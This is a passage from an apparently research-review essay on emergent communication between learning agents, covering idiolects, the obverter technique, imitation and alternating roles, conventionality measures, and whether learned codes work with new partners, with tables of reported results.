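Guessing gives 50%, and with three runs neither querying score is clearly above that. The fresh listener's result is better evidence about the speakers, because it doesn't depend on how well their original partners had learned. The fresh listener couldn't decode new combinations, even though 512 passes through a single episode's meanings made its task far easier than that of a listener in the game.

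The researchers don't report how well the fresh listener did on the combinations it trained on, so it's unclear how the speakers' invention failed. High accuracy would mean the speakers had given the meanings distinct messages but with no pattern that a newcomer could extend. Low accuracy would point to ambiguous messages.

The structure scores are low but hard to interpret. Posdis and bosdis each add up gaps between the largest and second-largest values, so they can't fall below zero, and even random messages usually score above it. On bosdis, the failed speakers scored higher than the rule-based one.

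### Is invention the bottleneck?

Listeners did better when the rule-based speaker supplied the code. Denamganaï and colleagues infer that the bottleneck "may be located in the constructivity aspects" of the task, and they urge researchers to concentrate on those. But the easier condition differed from the joint one in two ways, as they point out themselves. It removed the need to invent a code, and it also removed the instability of two agents learning at once, where each has to adapt to a partner that keeps changing. Two of the four possible combinations are missing:

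| | Partner fixed | Partner also learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Speaker must invent the code** | Not run | 53.6% and 51.6% |
| **Code supplied** | 62.8% and 62.6% | Not run |

The scores in the table are for one and two exposures, with four appearances per meaning in both conditions. The joint agents also had a smaller training budget than the listeners, 500,000 observations compared with five million. This difference alone might explain a gap of about ten points.

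It is also doubtful that the listeners' scores of about 63% reflect decoding, since they could have scored about as well by recognising earlier targets. A listener in the joint condition could have used the same shortcut however bad its speaker was, but it stayed near chance. This suggests that it had learned less in general because of too little or unstable training, not because of its speaker.

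The low structure scores after joint training are also weak evidence that the speaker couldn't have made a better code, because a poor code can result from failure as well as cause it. While the listener is guessing, its answers don't depend on the message. The speaker's reward doesn't either, so the speaker can't learn which messages would be better. Rita and colleagues found a related problem in ordinary referential games, where the code stays the same. They traced unstructured codes mainly to pairs that had adapted too closely to each other on the training objects. When they controlled how far the listener's training went, the speakers developed more compositional codes that also generalised better.

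Another way to change the listener's influence is to replace the listener repeatedly. In *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (2019), one speaker trained with 50 new listeners in succession, each for 6,000 iterations, and had to teach its code to each one. Combining this method with the meta-referential game would show whether speakers invent better codes when they can't rely on a familiar listener.

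The most direct check would be to fill the upper-left cell of the table by training speakers against a fixed listener. If these speakers learned to make a readable code in each episode, that would suggest joint training fails because both agents are learning at once. If they still failed with five million observations, the case for an invention bottleneck would be much stronger. Filling the lower-right cell requires a speaker that is still learning but doesn't have to invent a code, such as one learning to copy the rule-based speaker's code from examples. If listeners did badly with this speaker, instability would be the likelier explanation.

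### Does constructivity depend on receptivity?

In the 2026 paper, Denamganaï defends testing only listeners by arguing that receptivity is a "structural gatekeeper" for constructivity. He argues that a prover that can't make sense of unfamiliar statements falls back on familiar proof steps and tries them more or less at random, so a failure of receptivity would necessarily make constructivity fail too. This answers the objection that testing how well theorem provers read messages may be the wrong test, since they write proofs.

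This is plausible for proofs, since a prover can hardly use a new lemma well without grasping what it means. But the speaker test is meant to measure making a convention for someone else, which is different from using a symbol that has just appeared. A speaker in the game has to assign symbols to what it sees, remember the assignments and stick to them, but it doesn't have to decode anyone's symbols.

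Existing agents show that the ability to speak clearly is at least partly separate from the ability to learn new codes. The benchmark's rule-based speaker produces messages that others can decode, but it can't decode any itself. When Cope and Schoots trained agents without altering any symbols, the speakers gave every observation its own symbol, but the listeners couldn't follow an unfamiliar code. Neither case refutes the gatekeeper argument, because a programmer wrote the first code and the second was formed during training. But since speaking clearly doesn't require the ability to learn new codes, the argument has to depend on something special about inventing them.

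Santoro and colleagues suggest that young children may adopt simple conventions before they can construct useful ones. This fits the idea that receptivity comes first, but it is only an example of receptivity without constructivity. The gatekeeper argument is the stronger claim that constructivity never occurs without receptivity.

Even if that claim is true and a low listener score predicts a low speaker score, a high listener score would not predict how well a model does as a speaker, so listener scores can't replace a speaker test. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B made no mistakes as a listener but might still be unable to make a code that anyone else could read. If invention was the bottleneck in the 2022 experiment, such gaps between listener and speaker performance should be common.

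Running the same ten provers as speakers would test the argument, which predicts that no model with a poor listener score will make new codes that a suitable listener can decode. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, which scored 65% as a listener, would be an obvious model to try. To succeed as a speaker in the word version, it could number the items of each category as they appear and keep to its list, which may well be easier than working out another speaker's code. One clear success by a model that had failed as a listener for lack of ability would refute the claim of necessity.

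Failure would be less informative, because the five weakest listeners might do badly in any long episode, whichever role they had. A control task of the same length with no new symbols would help distinguish this problem from a lack of constructivity.

The worked examples would also need to change. Examples of a good speaker would show a finished positional code, and a model could copy its arrangement without devising one. An experimenter could instead explain the rules and the answer format without showing a code, so that the model has to choose both the arrangement and the symbols.

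## Does an agent that understands a code also speak it?

An agent could do well as both speaker and listener while speaking one code and understanding another. Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, checked for this by pairing trained agents with copies of themselves. An agent that speaks the code it understands should do as well in self-play as in cross-play, where its partner is a different agent.

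In one game, both agents speak and listen. Each sees one half of a picture of a coloured shape, along with ten captions, one of which is correct. In more than four fifths of the pictures, only one agent can see the shape. The agents send each other an eight-bit message, and then each picks a caption. They succeed only if both are right.

Agents trained in pairs often succeeded in cross-play, but in self-play their success rate fell to 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten captions. Graesser and colleagues also trained groups of three, four, five, eight and ten agents, in which every pair played equally often. In these groups, self-play and cross-play scores were indistinguishable.

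The paired agents had developed idiolects, codes that one agent speaks and its partner understands but does not speak. Lewis's smallest game shows how this can happen. Suppose agent X sends A in state 1 and B in state 2, agent Y does the reverse, and each interprets signals by the other's system. They win every game together, but either would lose every game played with a copy of itself. The rewards don't discourage this, because each agent hears only the other.

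A third agent, Z, makes the arrangement unworkable. Z has to understand both X and Y, and if it can't tell which of them is speaking, they must use the same system. The same applies to every other pair, since the remaining agent listens to both. All three must therefore speak the same system, and each of them also understands it.

A shortage of signals can't fully explain the result, though, because eight binary digits make 256 messages, enough for three agents to use three separate codes for the game's 71 possible captions. Perhaps the listeners found one code easier to learn than two. Graesser and colleagues showed that a shared code can develop without a built-in mechanism that makes an agent speak as it listens.

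In *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019) found idiolects in a game closer to a conversation. One agent sees a fruit and the other sees two tools. They take turns sending single symbols from a vocabulary of ten until one of them picks a tool, and both earn a reward if it is the better tool for that fruit. Which agent sees the fruit, which sees the tools and which goes first are all random, so both agents learn every part.

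Trained pairs picked the better tool 97.4% of the time. Pairs trained without communicating still managed 88.5%, because some tools are useful for most fruit. When an agent played with a copy of itself, the score fell to 67%, and to 65% with kinds of fruit not seen in training. Self-play was therefore worse than not communicating, as it is in Lewis's game when the players use opposite systems.

A score of 67% is still better than guessing between two tools, so the two idiolects might have partly overlapped. To find out, Bouchacourt and Baroni trained a classifier to identify the fruit and tools from the messages when agent A had the fruit and agent B had the tools. They tested it on conversations about the same objects with the roles reversed. The classifier did no better than guesses based on how common each object was. The agents' remaining success probably came from knowing which tools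 are generally useful.

In both experiments, the agents regularly spoke and listened, but this was not enough to make a pair share a code. Researchers have tried several ways to link speaking and understanding more closely.

### The obverter: choosing what one would understand

The obverter technique comes from earlier research on the evolution of language. A speaker can't observe what the listener will make of a message, so it assumes that the listener works as it does and chooses the message that it would best understand itself. Choi and colleagues used this technique in their same-or-different game with coloured shapes. Their speaker composes a message in four steps:

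1. It converts its image into a list of numbers and starts with an empty message.
2. It tries each of the five symbols as the next one. For each, it uses its own listening network to calculate how confident it would be that the message described its image.
3. It adds the symbol that gives the highest confidence.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until its confidence exceeds 95% or the message has 20 symbols.

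The speaker's weights stay fixed while it composes a message. Only the listener learns, by adjusting its weights towards the right answer. The agents switch roles after every 20 batches of games. Because each agent uses the same network in both roles, what it learns about its partner's messages also affects the messages it composes later.

An obverter agent will almost never fail a self-play test, because it has already tried each message on itself. But it may use a different code from its partner. After 6,940 rounds, Choi and colleagues' agents were right in 93% of games, yet they had no messages in common for the same object. Each agent could evidently understand most of the other's messages without using them for the same objects itself. By round 16,760, the overlap between their messages had risen to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1.

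Lewis's game with two extra signals, C and D, shows why researchers need a third measure alongside self-play and cross-play:

| Arrangement | Cross-play | Self-play | Both use the same signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y use A and B in opposite ways, and each understands only the other | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| X uses A and B, Y uses C and D, and both understand all four | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| X and Y use A and B in the same way, and both understand them | 100% | 100% | 100% |

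The last column is conventionality, or how often two agents use the same symbol for the same thing in the same scene. In the second arrangement, each agent understands its own symbols and the other's, but they still have separate idiolects.

The obverter works only if the speaker can perform the listener's task. Choi and colleagues note that all agents must therefore have the same network design. The speaker also can't use the technique if it sees one picture and the listener has to choose among several that the speaker can't see.

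### Shared embeddings and self-play during training

An agent can also have separate networks for speaking and listening, with a looser link between them. In *NeLLCom-X*, Lian, Verhoef and Bisazza (2024) had such agents learn a small artificial language from examples and then talk to each other. Each sentence in the language describes who did what to whom and ends with the verb. Either the subject or the object can come first, and a marker may follow the object to identify it.

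Lian and colleagues connected the speaking and listening networks in two ways. The first is through shared embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word and meaning inside a network. The speaking network turns meanings into words, and the listening network does the reverse. Because both use the same embeddings, learning in one role also changes the embeddings used in the other.

The second link is self-play during training. After every ten turns with a partner, an agent takes one turn with itself. Its speaking network describes 320 meanings to its own listening network, and both adjust their weights according to how many the listening network gets right.

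To test whether the self-play turns were necessary, Lian and colleagues trained 20 pairs with them and 20 without. In each pair, one agent had already learned a language that put the subject first in 80% of sentences, and the other a language that did so in 20%. Both languages marked the object in only 20% of sentences, so a listener usually had to rely on word order.

Without self-play turns, the agents learned to understand their partners but became extremely bad at understanding their own sentences. Many pairs had dropped the marker and settled on opposite word orders. To say that Tom chases Jerry, one agent would say "Tom Jerry chase" and the other "Jerry Tom chase". Each agent interpreted what it heard using its partner's word order, so it would take its own sentence to mean that Jerry chases Tom.

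The shared embeddings probably failed to prevent this because the agents already agreed on the words. Their idiolects differed in how they arranged those words, which depends on the parts of the networks that stay separate.

This experiment shows that pairs of this design need self-play turns, but it leaves open whether larger groups do, because Lian and colleagues used self-play in all their groups, which had up to 20 agents. Graesser and colleagues' results suggest that a third agent might have been enough without self-play. Self-play turns also give an agent practice at what a self-play test measures. An agent that passes the test afterwards may have a private code, so it still needs to be tested with other agents.

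### Copying the speaker

Toquebiau and colleagues added imitation, in which an agent that has just heard a symbol also practises saying it. They trained populations of agents. For each game, the program picks two agents at random and makes one the speaker and the other the listener. Both see the same scene of two to ten objects, depending on the dataset. The speaker sends a single symbol, from a vocabulary of 100, to indicate one of the objects, called the topic. The listener sees the objects in a different order and has to pick out the topic.

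Each agent has one network that encodes objects and another that encodes symbols, and it uses both networks in both roles. The similarity between an object e and a symbol w depends on how well their encodings match:

sim(e, w) = f(e) · g(w) / √E

Here f(e) and g(w) are the two encodings, each a list of E numbers. As a listener, the agent picks the object most similar to the symbol. As a speaker, it needs a symbol that fits the topic better than it fits the other objects, so it gives each symbol a discrimination score:

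δ(t, w) = sim(t, w) − log Σ exp(sim(j, w))

The sum runs over every object j in the scene except the topic t. Suppose a scene contains three faces, one of which is the topic. One symbol has a similarity of 5 to the topic, 5 to the second face and 0 to the third. Another has a similarity of 3 to the topic and 0 to both of the others. The first symbol scores about 0 because it fits the second face as well as it fits the topic. The other symbol scores 2.3, so the speaker will almost always choose it, even though it fits the topic less well.

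A listener gives each object a probability proportional to exp(sim(e, w)), so δ is exactly the logarithm of the odds the agent itself would give the topic if it heard w. In the example, the agent would give the topic a probability of about 50% after the first symbol and 91% after the second. These speakers therefore use a form of the obverter, and the network design already ties what they say to what they would understand.

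After each game, the two agents adjust their weights to reduce these losses:

speaker's loss = −R · log π_S(w)

listener's loss = −log p_L(t | w) − 0.2 · log π_L(w)

The speaker's loss again uses the REINFORCE rule, where R is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss and π_S(w) is the probability that the speaker gave to the symbol it sent, w. The first term of the listener's loss trains the listener to pick the topic when it hears w. The second is the imitation term, where π_L(w) is the probability that the listener would have sent w if it had been the speaker. The listener imitates the speaker even after they lose a game, because under this method the speaker's choice counts as valid and the listener has to adapt.

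To measure conventionality, Toquebiau and colleagues show every agent the same scene and topic and calculate the probability that two agents drawn at random would use the same symbol. If eight of ten agents use one symbol and the other two both use another, 29 of the 45 possible pairs match, so conventionality is about 64%.

### What changes when roles are fixed

Toquebiau and colleagues compared populations of ten agents that took both roles with populations in which five agents always spoke and five always listened. They also trained a version of the alternating population without imitation. The table shows average success and conventionality over ten runs, after two million games each:

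| Dataset (objects per scene) | Alternating, with imitation | Alternating, no imitation | Fixed roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColorReference, patches of colour (3) | 99.1% / 93.2% | 99.5% / 76.5% | 97.4% / 5.8% |
| ManyNames, objects in photographs (2) | 99.6% / 94.1% | 99.1% / 53.8% | 97.9% / 1.6% |
| CelebA, celebrity faces (10) | 97.4% / 82.7% | 98.6% / 68.4% | 88.5% / 13.8% |
| MSCOCO, everyday scenes (10) | 96.5% / 81.9% | 97.9% / 66.5% | 82.6% / 10.1% |

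Populations of fixed-role agents can evidently solve the game without a common code. Each speaker uses its own set of symbols, and the listeners learn them all. A speaker that never listens doesn't hear the other speakers, so it learns only from its own successes. It can succeed with its own symbols as long as the listeners keep adapting.

The two populations differ in success mostly because the fixed-role one learns more slowly. On CelebA, it needed about 20 million games to reach 95% success, while the alternating population needed about 500,000. At that level of success, conventionality was only 16% in the fixed-role population, compared with 74% in the alternating one. More training can therefore close the gap in success but does not produce a shared code.

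Alternation may not be the only reason for the difference in speed. Fixed speakers learn only from games they win. Alternating agents also learn the right answer whenever they listen, which improves the networks they also use for speaking.

The number of available symbols affects conventionality much more when roles are fixed than when they alternate. On CelebA, conventionality in fixed-role populations was 80.5% with 10 symbols, 18.5% with 100 and 6.1% with 500. This fits the reasoning from Lewis's game, since speakers can keep separate idiolects only if there are spare symbols. Alternating populations used between 31 and 35 symbols for most of their messages even when many more were available, and their conventionality stayed above 81%. A small vocabulary isn't a good substitute for alternation, though, because with only 10 symbols even the alternating agents won just 76% of games.

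### How much does imitation add?

On CelebA, alternating roles without imitation raised conventionality from 13.8% to 68.4%, and imitation raised it further to 82.7%. Imitation also roughly halved the number of symbols in common use, from 77 to 36. It slightly reduced success on three of the four datasets, perhaps because agents can make fewer distinctions with a smaller vocabulary.

Increasing the weight of the imitation term from 0.2 to 1 made this trade-off clearer, raising conventionality on CelebA to 87.3% but lowering success to 89.3%.

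Toquebiau and colleagues also added imitation to the fixed-role populations. With an imitation weight of 0.2, conventionality rose only from 13.8% to 18.9%. With a weight of 1, it reached 33.8%, while success fell to 76.6%. They conclude that imitation can't replace alternating roles.

However, this test gave imitation little chance to work, because only the listeners imitated and they never spoke. Imitation could affect the speakers only indirectly, by changing which symbols the listeners understood best. A fairer test would let fixed speakers overhear and copy each other. If they then developed a shared code, the important factor would be hearing other speakers, and alternating roles would be just one way to provide that.

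These agents depend heavily on the discrimination score, especially when a scene contains more objects. When speakers chose symbols by their similarity to the topic alone, without checking whether the symbols also fit the other objects, success on CelebA was 38%, compared with 98.6% for the other alternating population without imitation. With only two or three objects per scene, the similarity-based speakers' success rate was still 82% to 85%.

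These experiments establish the effect of alternating roles only for agents that use the same networks to speak and to listen. They don't show what alternation would do in a population of ten agents with separate networks for each role. Results from Graesser and colleagues' groups suggest that a shared code could still develop, but the idiolects in two-agent experiments show that alternation is not always enough without a strong link between speaking and listening.

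### Larger populations and new listeners

Toquebiau and colleagues trained populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents on ManyNames, with each agent playing an average of 100,000 games. Success fell slightly as the populations grew, from 99.0% to 97.4% to 95.9%, but conventionality stayed between 91% and 92%. So even 1,000 agents could arrive at largely the same code without central control, although this took 50 million games.

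In another experiment on CelebA, the same two agents played 10, 100 or 500 games in a row before changing partners. Success declined as these runs became longer, even when the agents updated their weights after every game. A likely reason is that agents who keep the same partner for a long time adapt too closely to it, much as the isolated pairs did.

A shared code also made learning easier for a newcomer. The researchers trained populations of 100 agents on ColorReference with different amounts of imitation until each reached 95% success. They then trained a new agent as a listener in each population. The new agent needed about 10,000 games on average to reach 95% success in populations without imitation, but fewer than 5,000 in those with the strongest imitation, which had the most conventional codes.

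Toquebiau and colleagues attribute this to the newcomer hearing speakers who agree more closely on how to use the symbols, and having fewer symbols to learn. Because imitation changes both at once, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes to the benefit.

These results apply only to one-symbol messages. On CelebA, each symbol came to stand for features that tend to occur together, such as smiling, young and blond-haired, or older, grey-haired and male. Such a code has no parts to recombine, so we can't tell from these experiments whether alternation also leads agents to share a compositional code. To share one, agents would need to match in word order as well as words, and Lian and colleagues' agents had opposite word orders.

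The fixed vocabulary also limits what the experiments can show about inventing conventions. Every agent has all 100 symbols from the start, and random initial weights give each symbol a slight bias towards some objects. Toquebiau and colleagues acknowledge that their agents therefore never need to introduce a new symbol in response to a situation.

### When the choice of roles makes no difference

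Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Influence Between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, studied how agents' perception of objects affects what they communicate, and the reverse. They reached the same conclusions whether agents had fixed or flexible roles. The agents described objects that differed in colour, size and shape, and some had vision networks trained to be especially sensitive to one of these attributes. Agents that were more sensitive to size, for example, conveyed more about size.

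The researchers then repeated the main experiments, this time having the program randomly choose which agent in a pair would speak for each batch. The results were essentially the same, with slightly lower rewards.

This is consistent with Toquebiau and colleagues' findings, because the two studies measured different things. Ohmer and colleagues measured which attributes the messages conveyed, and two agents can both convey size while using different symbols for "small". The researchers note that their flexible agents might not send the same messages, so when they paired an agent biased towards size with an ordinary agent, they analysed each agent's messages separately.

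Researchers can therefore reasonably use fixed roles to study what agents communicate about, or whether a listener can use the information. But a high success rate with fixed roles is weak evidence that a population has a common convention, because populations can have 98% success and 2% conventionality.

### Do people listen better after speaking?

An experiment with people suggests that playing one role can also change how someone performs in the other. In *Speak before you listen* (Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues, 2021), 120 fluent English speakers played both roles in an online game with an imaginary partner. Half played the speaker first, and the other half played the listener first.

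In the crucial games, players saw three objects, such as a blue boot, a blue fish and a green boot, and the speaker could use only one word. If the speaker says "boot", the word fits both boots. But a speaker who meant the green one could have said "green", which fits nothing else, so a listener who reasons about the speaker's choice will pick the blue boot. Inferring what a speaker probably intended, beyond the literal meaning of the words, is called pragmatic reasoning.

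People who had played the speaker first were more likely to pick the object that pragmatic reasoning favours. Over all the crucial games, they chose it reliably more often than the alternative, whether the word named a colour or a shape, while people who listened first did not. Playing more games as a listener made no significant difference, so the improvement seems to have come from speaking. Playing the listener first had no clear effect on how people spoke.

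These listeners seem to have interpreted words based on what they would have said as speakers. This is the reverse of the obverter approach, in which a speaker chooses words based on how it would interpret them as a listener.

Sikos and colleagues also report that people who chose more informative words as speakers were more pragmatic as listeners, but only if they had spoken first. The correlation was 0.20 in that group and −0.07 in the other. This result is less secure than the main one because the reported tests use 120 data points per group, although each group had only 60 participants. With 60 data points, neither the correlation of 0.20 nor the difference between the groups would be statistically significant.

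The players already knew what "boot" and "blue" meant, so the experiment tested how they used a familiar code, not whether they could learn or speak a new one. It still gives a reason to vary the order of roles when testing an agent that can learn during the test, because the agent's score as a listener might depend on whether it has already been the speaker.

### Alternation in training and a swap at test time

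Alternating roles during training changes what agents learn, whereas swapping roles at test time, with the weights frozen, shows what they have already learned. Toquebiau and colleagues studied alternation during training by comparing otherwise similar populations trained with and without it. Graesser and colleagues' self-play test swapped roles at test time and revealed that the agents in a pair had already developed idiolects.

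A poor score after a role swap can have different causes. If an agent has separate networks for speaking and listening and has only listened, it will fail as a speaker because its speaking network is untrained, however well it understands the code. Toquebiau and colleagues' fixed listeners would make a more interesting test. They have never spoken, but they could use the discrimination score to choose symbols they understand. If other listeners immediately understood those symbols, the fixed listeners would have learned to speak the code by learning to understand it.

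The Symbolic Behaviour Benchmark's role swap does not test whether an agent speaks the code it understands. An agent could score well in both roles by understanding the rule-based speaker's code as a listener and using a different code of its own as a speaker.

Swapping roles mid-episode would test this directly. The agent would first learn a new code as a listener in the supporting phase. It would then become the speaker and describe new combinations to a listener that already knew that code and could not learn another. To succeed, the agent would have to speak the code it had just learned rather than a habitual code of its own. The agents in the experiments above couldn't do this, because they learn a code by changing their weights over thousands of games. Passing the test would not show constructivity, since the agent would not have invented the code it spoke.

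## Does a learned convention work with a new partner?

Agents that share a code won't necessarily understand an agent from outside their population, even if there are 1,000 of them. Suppose a game has ten meanings and ten symbols. There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to give each meaning its own symbol, and any of them wins every game if both players use it. Two of these codes chosen at random agree on one meaning on average, because each meaning has a one in ten chance of having the same symbol in both. A listener that trained on one code and hears the other is therefore right about as often as one that guesses.

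More training wouldn't help with a new partner, because each pair already has a perfect score with its own code. Nothing in the game favours one code over another. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (Bullard, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) points out that a learning process that can produce one optimal code is just as likely to produce any relabelled version of it.

Cope and Schoots measured the effect in their game with three observations and five symbols. They trained six agents separately, each playing both roles. Every agent was always right when it played with itself. Pairs of agents that had never trained together were right only 39% of the time, and guessing gives 33%.

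An agent might succeed with a stranger because it learns the stranger's code, because it uses a code that the stranger could work out without examples, or because the game never needed a shared code. Only the first is evidence of learning a new convention, but all three can produce the same score.

### Learning the stranger's code

If the stranger belongs to a group with an established convention, an agent can prepare by observing the group. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, trained agents together in simulation and also gave them a few examples of what members of the real group do. Each simulated player learns to maximise

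expected reward + λ · Σ log π(a | s)

The sum runs over the examples, and π(a | s) is the probability that the player would take the group member's action, a, in situation s. The weight λ, which was 1 in the experiments, sets how much the examples count. The players learn to win from the reward, and the examples steer them towards the group's way of winning. In a traffic game, ten drivers could avoid collisions by all keeping left or all keeping right, and two examples per driver were enough for the players to adopt the group's side.

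In one language game, the speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to the listener, who must move to that landmark. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give the landmarks different symbols, and separately trained pairs did badly. With a few examples, the combined method produced both speakers and listeners that worked well with the group.

Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried copying the examples without any simulated play. This was enough for speakers, which had only three pairings to learn, but it failed badly for listeners. A listener also has to learn how to reach a landmark from wherever it is, and it can't learn that from a few examples of movement. A listener that only had to point at the landmark would have as few pairings to copy as the speaker, so the failure is weak evidence about listening in general.

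These agents learn their partners' code, but they store it in their weights before they first meet those partners. They would need new examples and new training to work with a partner that uses a different code.

Zhu, Neubig and Bisk (2021), in *Few-shot Language Coordination by Modeling Theory of Mind*, had a speaker adapt to each new listener within 20 games. They trained 120 listeners, each knowing 5,000 words drawn in different proportions from ten natural languages, and kept 20 for the final test. The speaker knew all ten languages. For each picture, it wrote five descriptions in each language and used a model of the listener to predict which of the 50 was most likely to lead the listener to the right picture out of ten. It then updated this model from the listener's choices. The researchers had trained the model on other listeners so that a few small updates would fit it to a new one.

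Speakers that used the adaptive model succeeded in 58% of games with unfamiliar listeners. Speakers that sent their own most probable description succeeded in 37%, and speakers that planned with a fixed model of a familiar listener succeeded in 43%. Speakers that used the actual listener in place of a model succeeded in 91%, so the adaptive model closed about two fifths of the gap between 37% and 91%. The adaptive model's predictions also became more accurate during a session, which is direct evidence that it was adapting.

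However, the speaker learned only which existing languages its partner understood, and didn't have to learn or invent any new pairings of words and meanings. Zhu and colleagues left the reverse case, a listener that adapts to its speaker, to future work.

A more recent method also trains agents to identify which of several known conventions a partner follows. In *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026), two cooks play repeated rounds in which they must settle on one of three recipes without a message channel. The researchers first train a set of partners against simple hand-written cooks, then freeze these partners and train the final agent with them. Since only one side learns at a time, the two can't develop private signals together, which the paper proves under certain assumptions. The agents did better than earlier methods, both with adaptive partners they hadn't seen in training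 and in a study with 25 people.

Cope and Schoots's randomised channels come closest to teaching agents to learn any code. When the program relabelled all five symbols in every training episode, strangers' success rose from 39% to 96%. Relabelling two symbols helped somewhat, but results varied greatly between pairs. Mutation, which changes individual symbols during the teaching phase, raised success to 98% when it affected 30% of symbols. When it affected every symbol, strangers scored only 49% because those speakers were poor at making their own codes.

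With relabelling, only the listener adapts. Two strangers may therefore each use a fixed private code and still succeed, because each can learn the other's code in three steps. The result is strong evidence of receptivity but no evidence of constructivity.

Pairing agents with strangers also exposes some shortcuts that relabelling does not prevent. If two agents had learned to undo the relabelling by running through the vocabulary in a fixed order, this would probably fail with a stranger, who would expect a different order.

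### Codes that a stranger could work out

Bullard and colleagues looked for conditions under which agents could communicate with new partners without a teaching phase. They changed the referential game so that each message took some effort to send, like the energy a robot needs to move a limb, and some goals came up more often than others. An efficient code uses the lowest-effort messages for the most common goals. For example, if one goal occurs 70% of the time and another 30%, and two messages take 1 and 2 units of effort, the efficient code averages 1.3 units per game and the reverse averages 1.7. Two agents can arrive at the same code separately because no other code takes as little effort on average.

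Both changes are necessary. If all goals are equally common, swapping two goals doesn't change the average cost, and if all messages are free, swapping two messages doesn't either. The researchers tested every combination with five goals. The scores are the average probability that a listener gave to a stranger's actual goal:

| | Goals equally common | Some goals commoner |
|---|---|---|
| **Free messages** | 20% | 27% |
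| **Costly messages** | 20% | 93% |

When all goals are equally common, guessing would score 20%. When some goals are more common than others, always naming the most common one would score 44%, so even the 27% score isn't evidence of communication.

In the successful game, one message used the least energy, and the other 16 formed four groups of four, with every message in a group using the same amount. A pair that trains alone saves energy by using the four messages in the lowest-energy group for four different goals, but the choice of message for each goal is arbitrary. Agents trained in such pairs scored 95% with their own partners and 24% with new ones.

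To avoid this, the researchers used *other-play*, a method that trains each agent with randomly relabelled versions of its partner. The relabelling swaps only messages of equal cost, so the agents learn to treat equal-cost messages as the same message and to use one cost level per goal. Other-play normally needs a list of the allowed swaps, but Bullard and colleagues' algorithm finds them by training several pairs and looking for relabellings that turn one pair's code into another's.

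Cope and Schoots note that relabelling the whole vocabulary is a form of other-play, but their episodes differ in starting with a teaching phase. Without that phase, the listener would have no way to interpret relabelled free symbols, as in the top row of the table.

Symbols meant to be interchangeable may not be so for language models. Numbers and letters have a familiar order, so two models could independently give the lowest number to the first item shown. They would then communicate successfully from the start, without learning anything from examples. A test of learning should therefore relabel the symbols, as the Symbolic Behaviour Benchmark does.

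Drawings are another way to avoid arbitrary pairings. In *Drawing with Strangers*, Kim (2026) trained 16 separate populations to communicate about images with line sketches. The sender drew one image, and the receiver chose a different image of the same kind from ten candidates. With handwritten digits, agents that had trained only with themselves were right 22.9% of the time with strangers from other populations. Agents from populations of 256 were right 89.8% of the time with strangers, close to the 95% they achieved within their own populations. With small colour photographs, accuracy with strangers rose from 15.7% for agents trained only with themselves to 46.0% for agents from populations of 64, compared with 60% within populations.

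Sketches from larger populations looked more like drawings a program had made purely to resemble the images, and the agents whose sketches were closest to those drawings did best with strangers. The sketches still looked very abstract to people. Variety was needed on both sides, because success with strangers rose much more slowly when many senders trained with a single receiver or many receivers with a single sender.

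Large populations might not solve the problem for symbols as they did for sketches. A digit looks the same to every population, so resemblance can guide them all to similar sketches. Two large populations using arbitrary, interchangeable symbols would still have no reason to choose the same code. The success of the sketches is also weak evidence about learning conventions, because the more a sketch resembles its object, the less its meaning depends on agreement.

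Other recent work lets agents rely on something in their shared surroundings. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), two separately trained agents must pick the same card without exchanging messages, which they do by reading each other's attention. *Theory of Scene* (2026) concludes that when language-model agents cannot communicate, they coordinate better by reasoning from the scene they share than by trying to predict one another.

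### Codes that are easier to teach

Training a speaker with a succession of listeners can also make its code easier for new listeners to learn, though they still have to learn it. In *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, Fushan Li and Michael Bowling trained a speaker with 50 listeners in succession to describe each of 32 coloured shapes with two symbols. New listeners then learned its code faster than the code of a speaker that had kept one listener throughout. The code was also more structured, with a topsim of 0.59 compared with 0.51.

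Each replacement listener started at 20% accuracy, the rate expected from guessing among five candidates, so the speaker's experience had not made its code understandable to a new listener at first. To measure how easily a code could be taught, Li and Bowling gave new listeners 1,000 iterations of 100 games each, whereas Cope and Schoots's agents needed only three teaching steps.

The benefit was smaller when the speaker had ten listeners and the researchers replaced them one at a time. Topsim stayed at about 0.56, but rose to 0.59 when they replaced all ten at once. Li and Bowling attribute this to the size of the disruption. Replacing one listener in ten lowered success only to about 82%, which put little pressure on the speaker to change its messages. Replacing all ten lowered success to 20%, so the speaker began to vary its messages again and could move to a code that new listeners learned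 more easily.

### Failures that have nothing to do with codes

New partners can also fail in games that don't require an agreed convention. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button has two bulbs, and the pet determines whether the odd- or even-numbered one lights up. Bob sees the lit bulb and names the pet. He can always be right by checking whether the bulb's number is odd or even, whichever button Alice presses. But when Bob trains with one Alice, he learns only about the bulbs she tends to light, and he fails with another Alice. Training him with an Alice who pressed buttons at random led him to name the pet correctly every time with every partner.

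The same weakness affected Overcooked, a popular test in which two players prepare dishes in a small kitchen. In one kitchen, agents scored 163 with their training partners and 59 with strangers. Gessler and colleagues then started training from situations that arose when different agents played together, but still never trained an agent with a stranger. The agents scored 184 with their training partners and 140 with strangers, so much of the original gap had come from unfamiliar situations rather than incompatible conventions.

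Relabelling a partner's signals after a few successful games would help distinguish these explanations:

| Why the agent succeeds | First games with a stranger | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| It learns codes during play | Near chance | Falls, then recovers |
| It uses a code that strangers can work out | High | Falls and stays low |
| It has trained on a code that is easy to teach | Near chance until training | Falls until it trains again |
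| It copes with unfamiliar situations, and no code is needed | High | Stays high |

Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents would start high with the group they had observed, but they too would need new training after the relabelling.

### Agreeing on a convention during play

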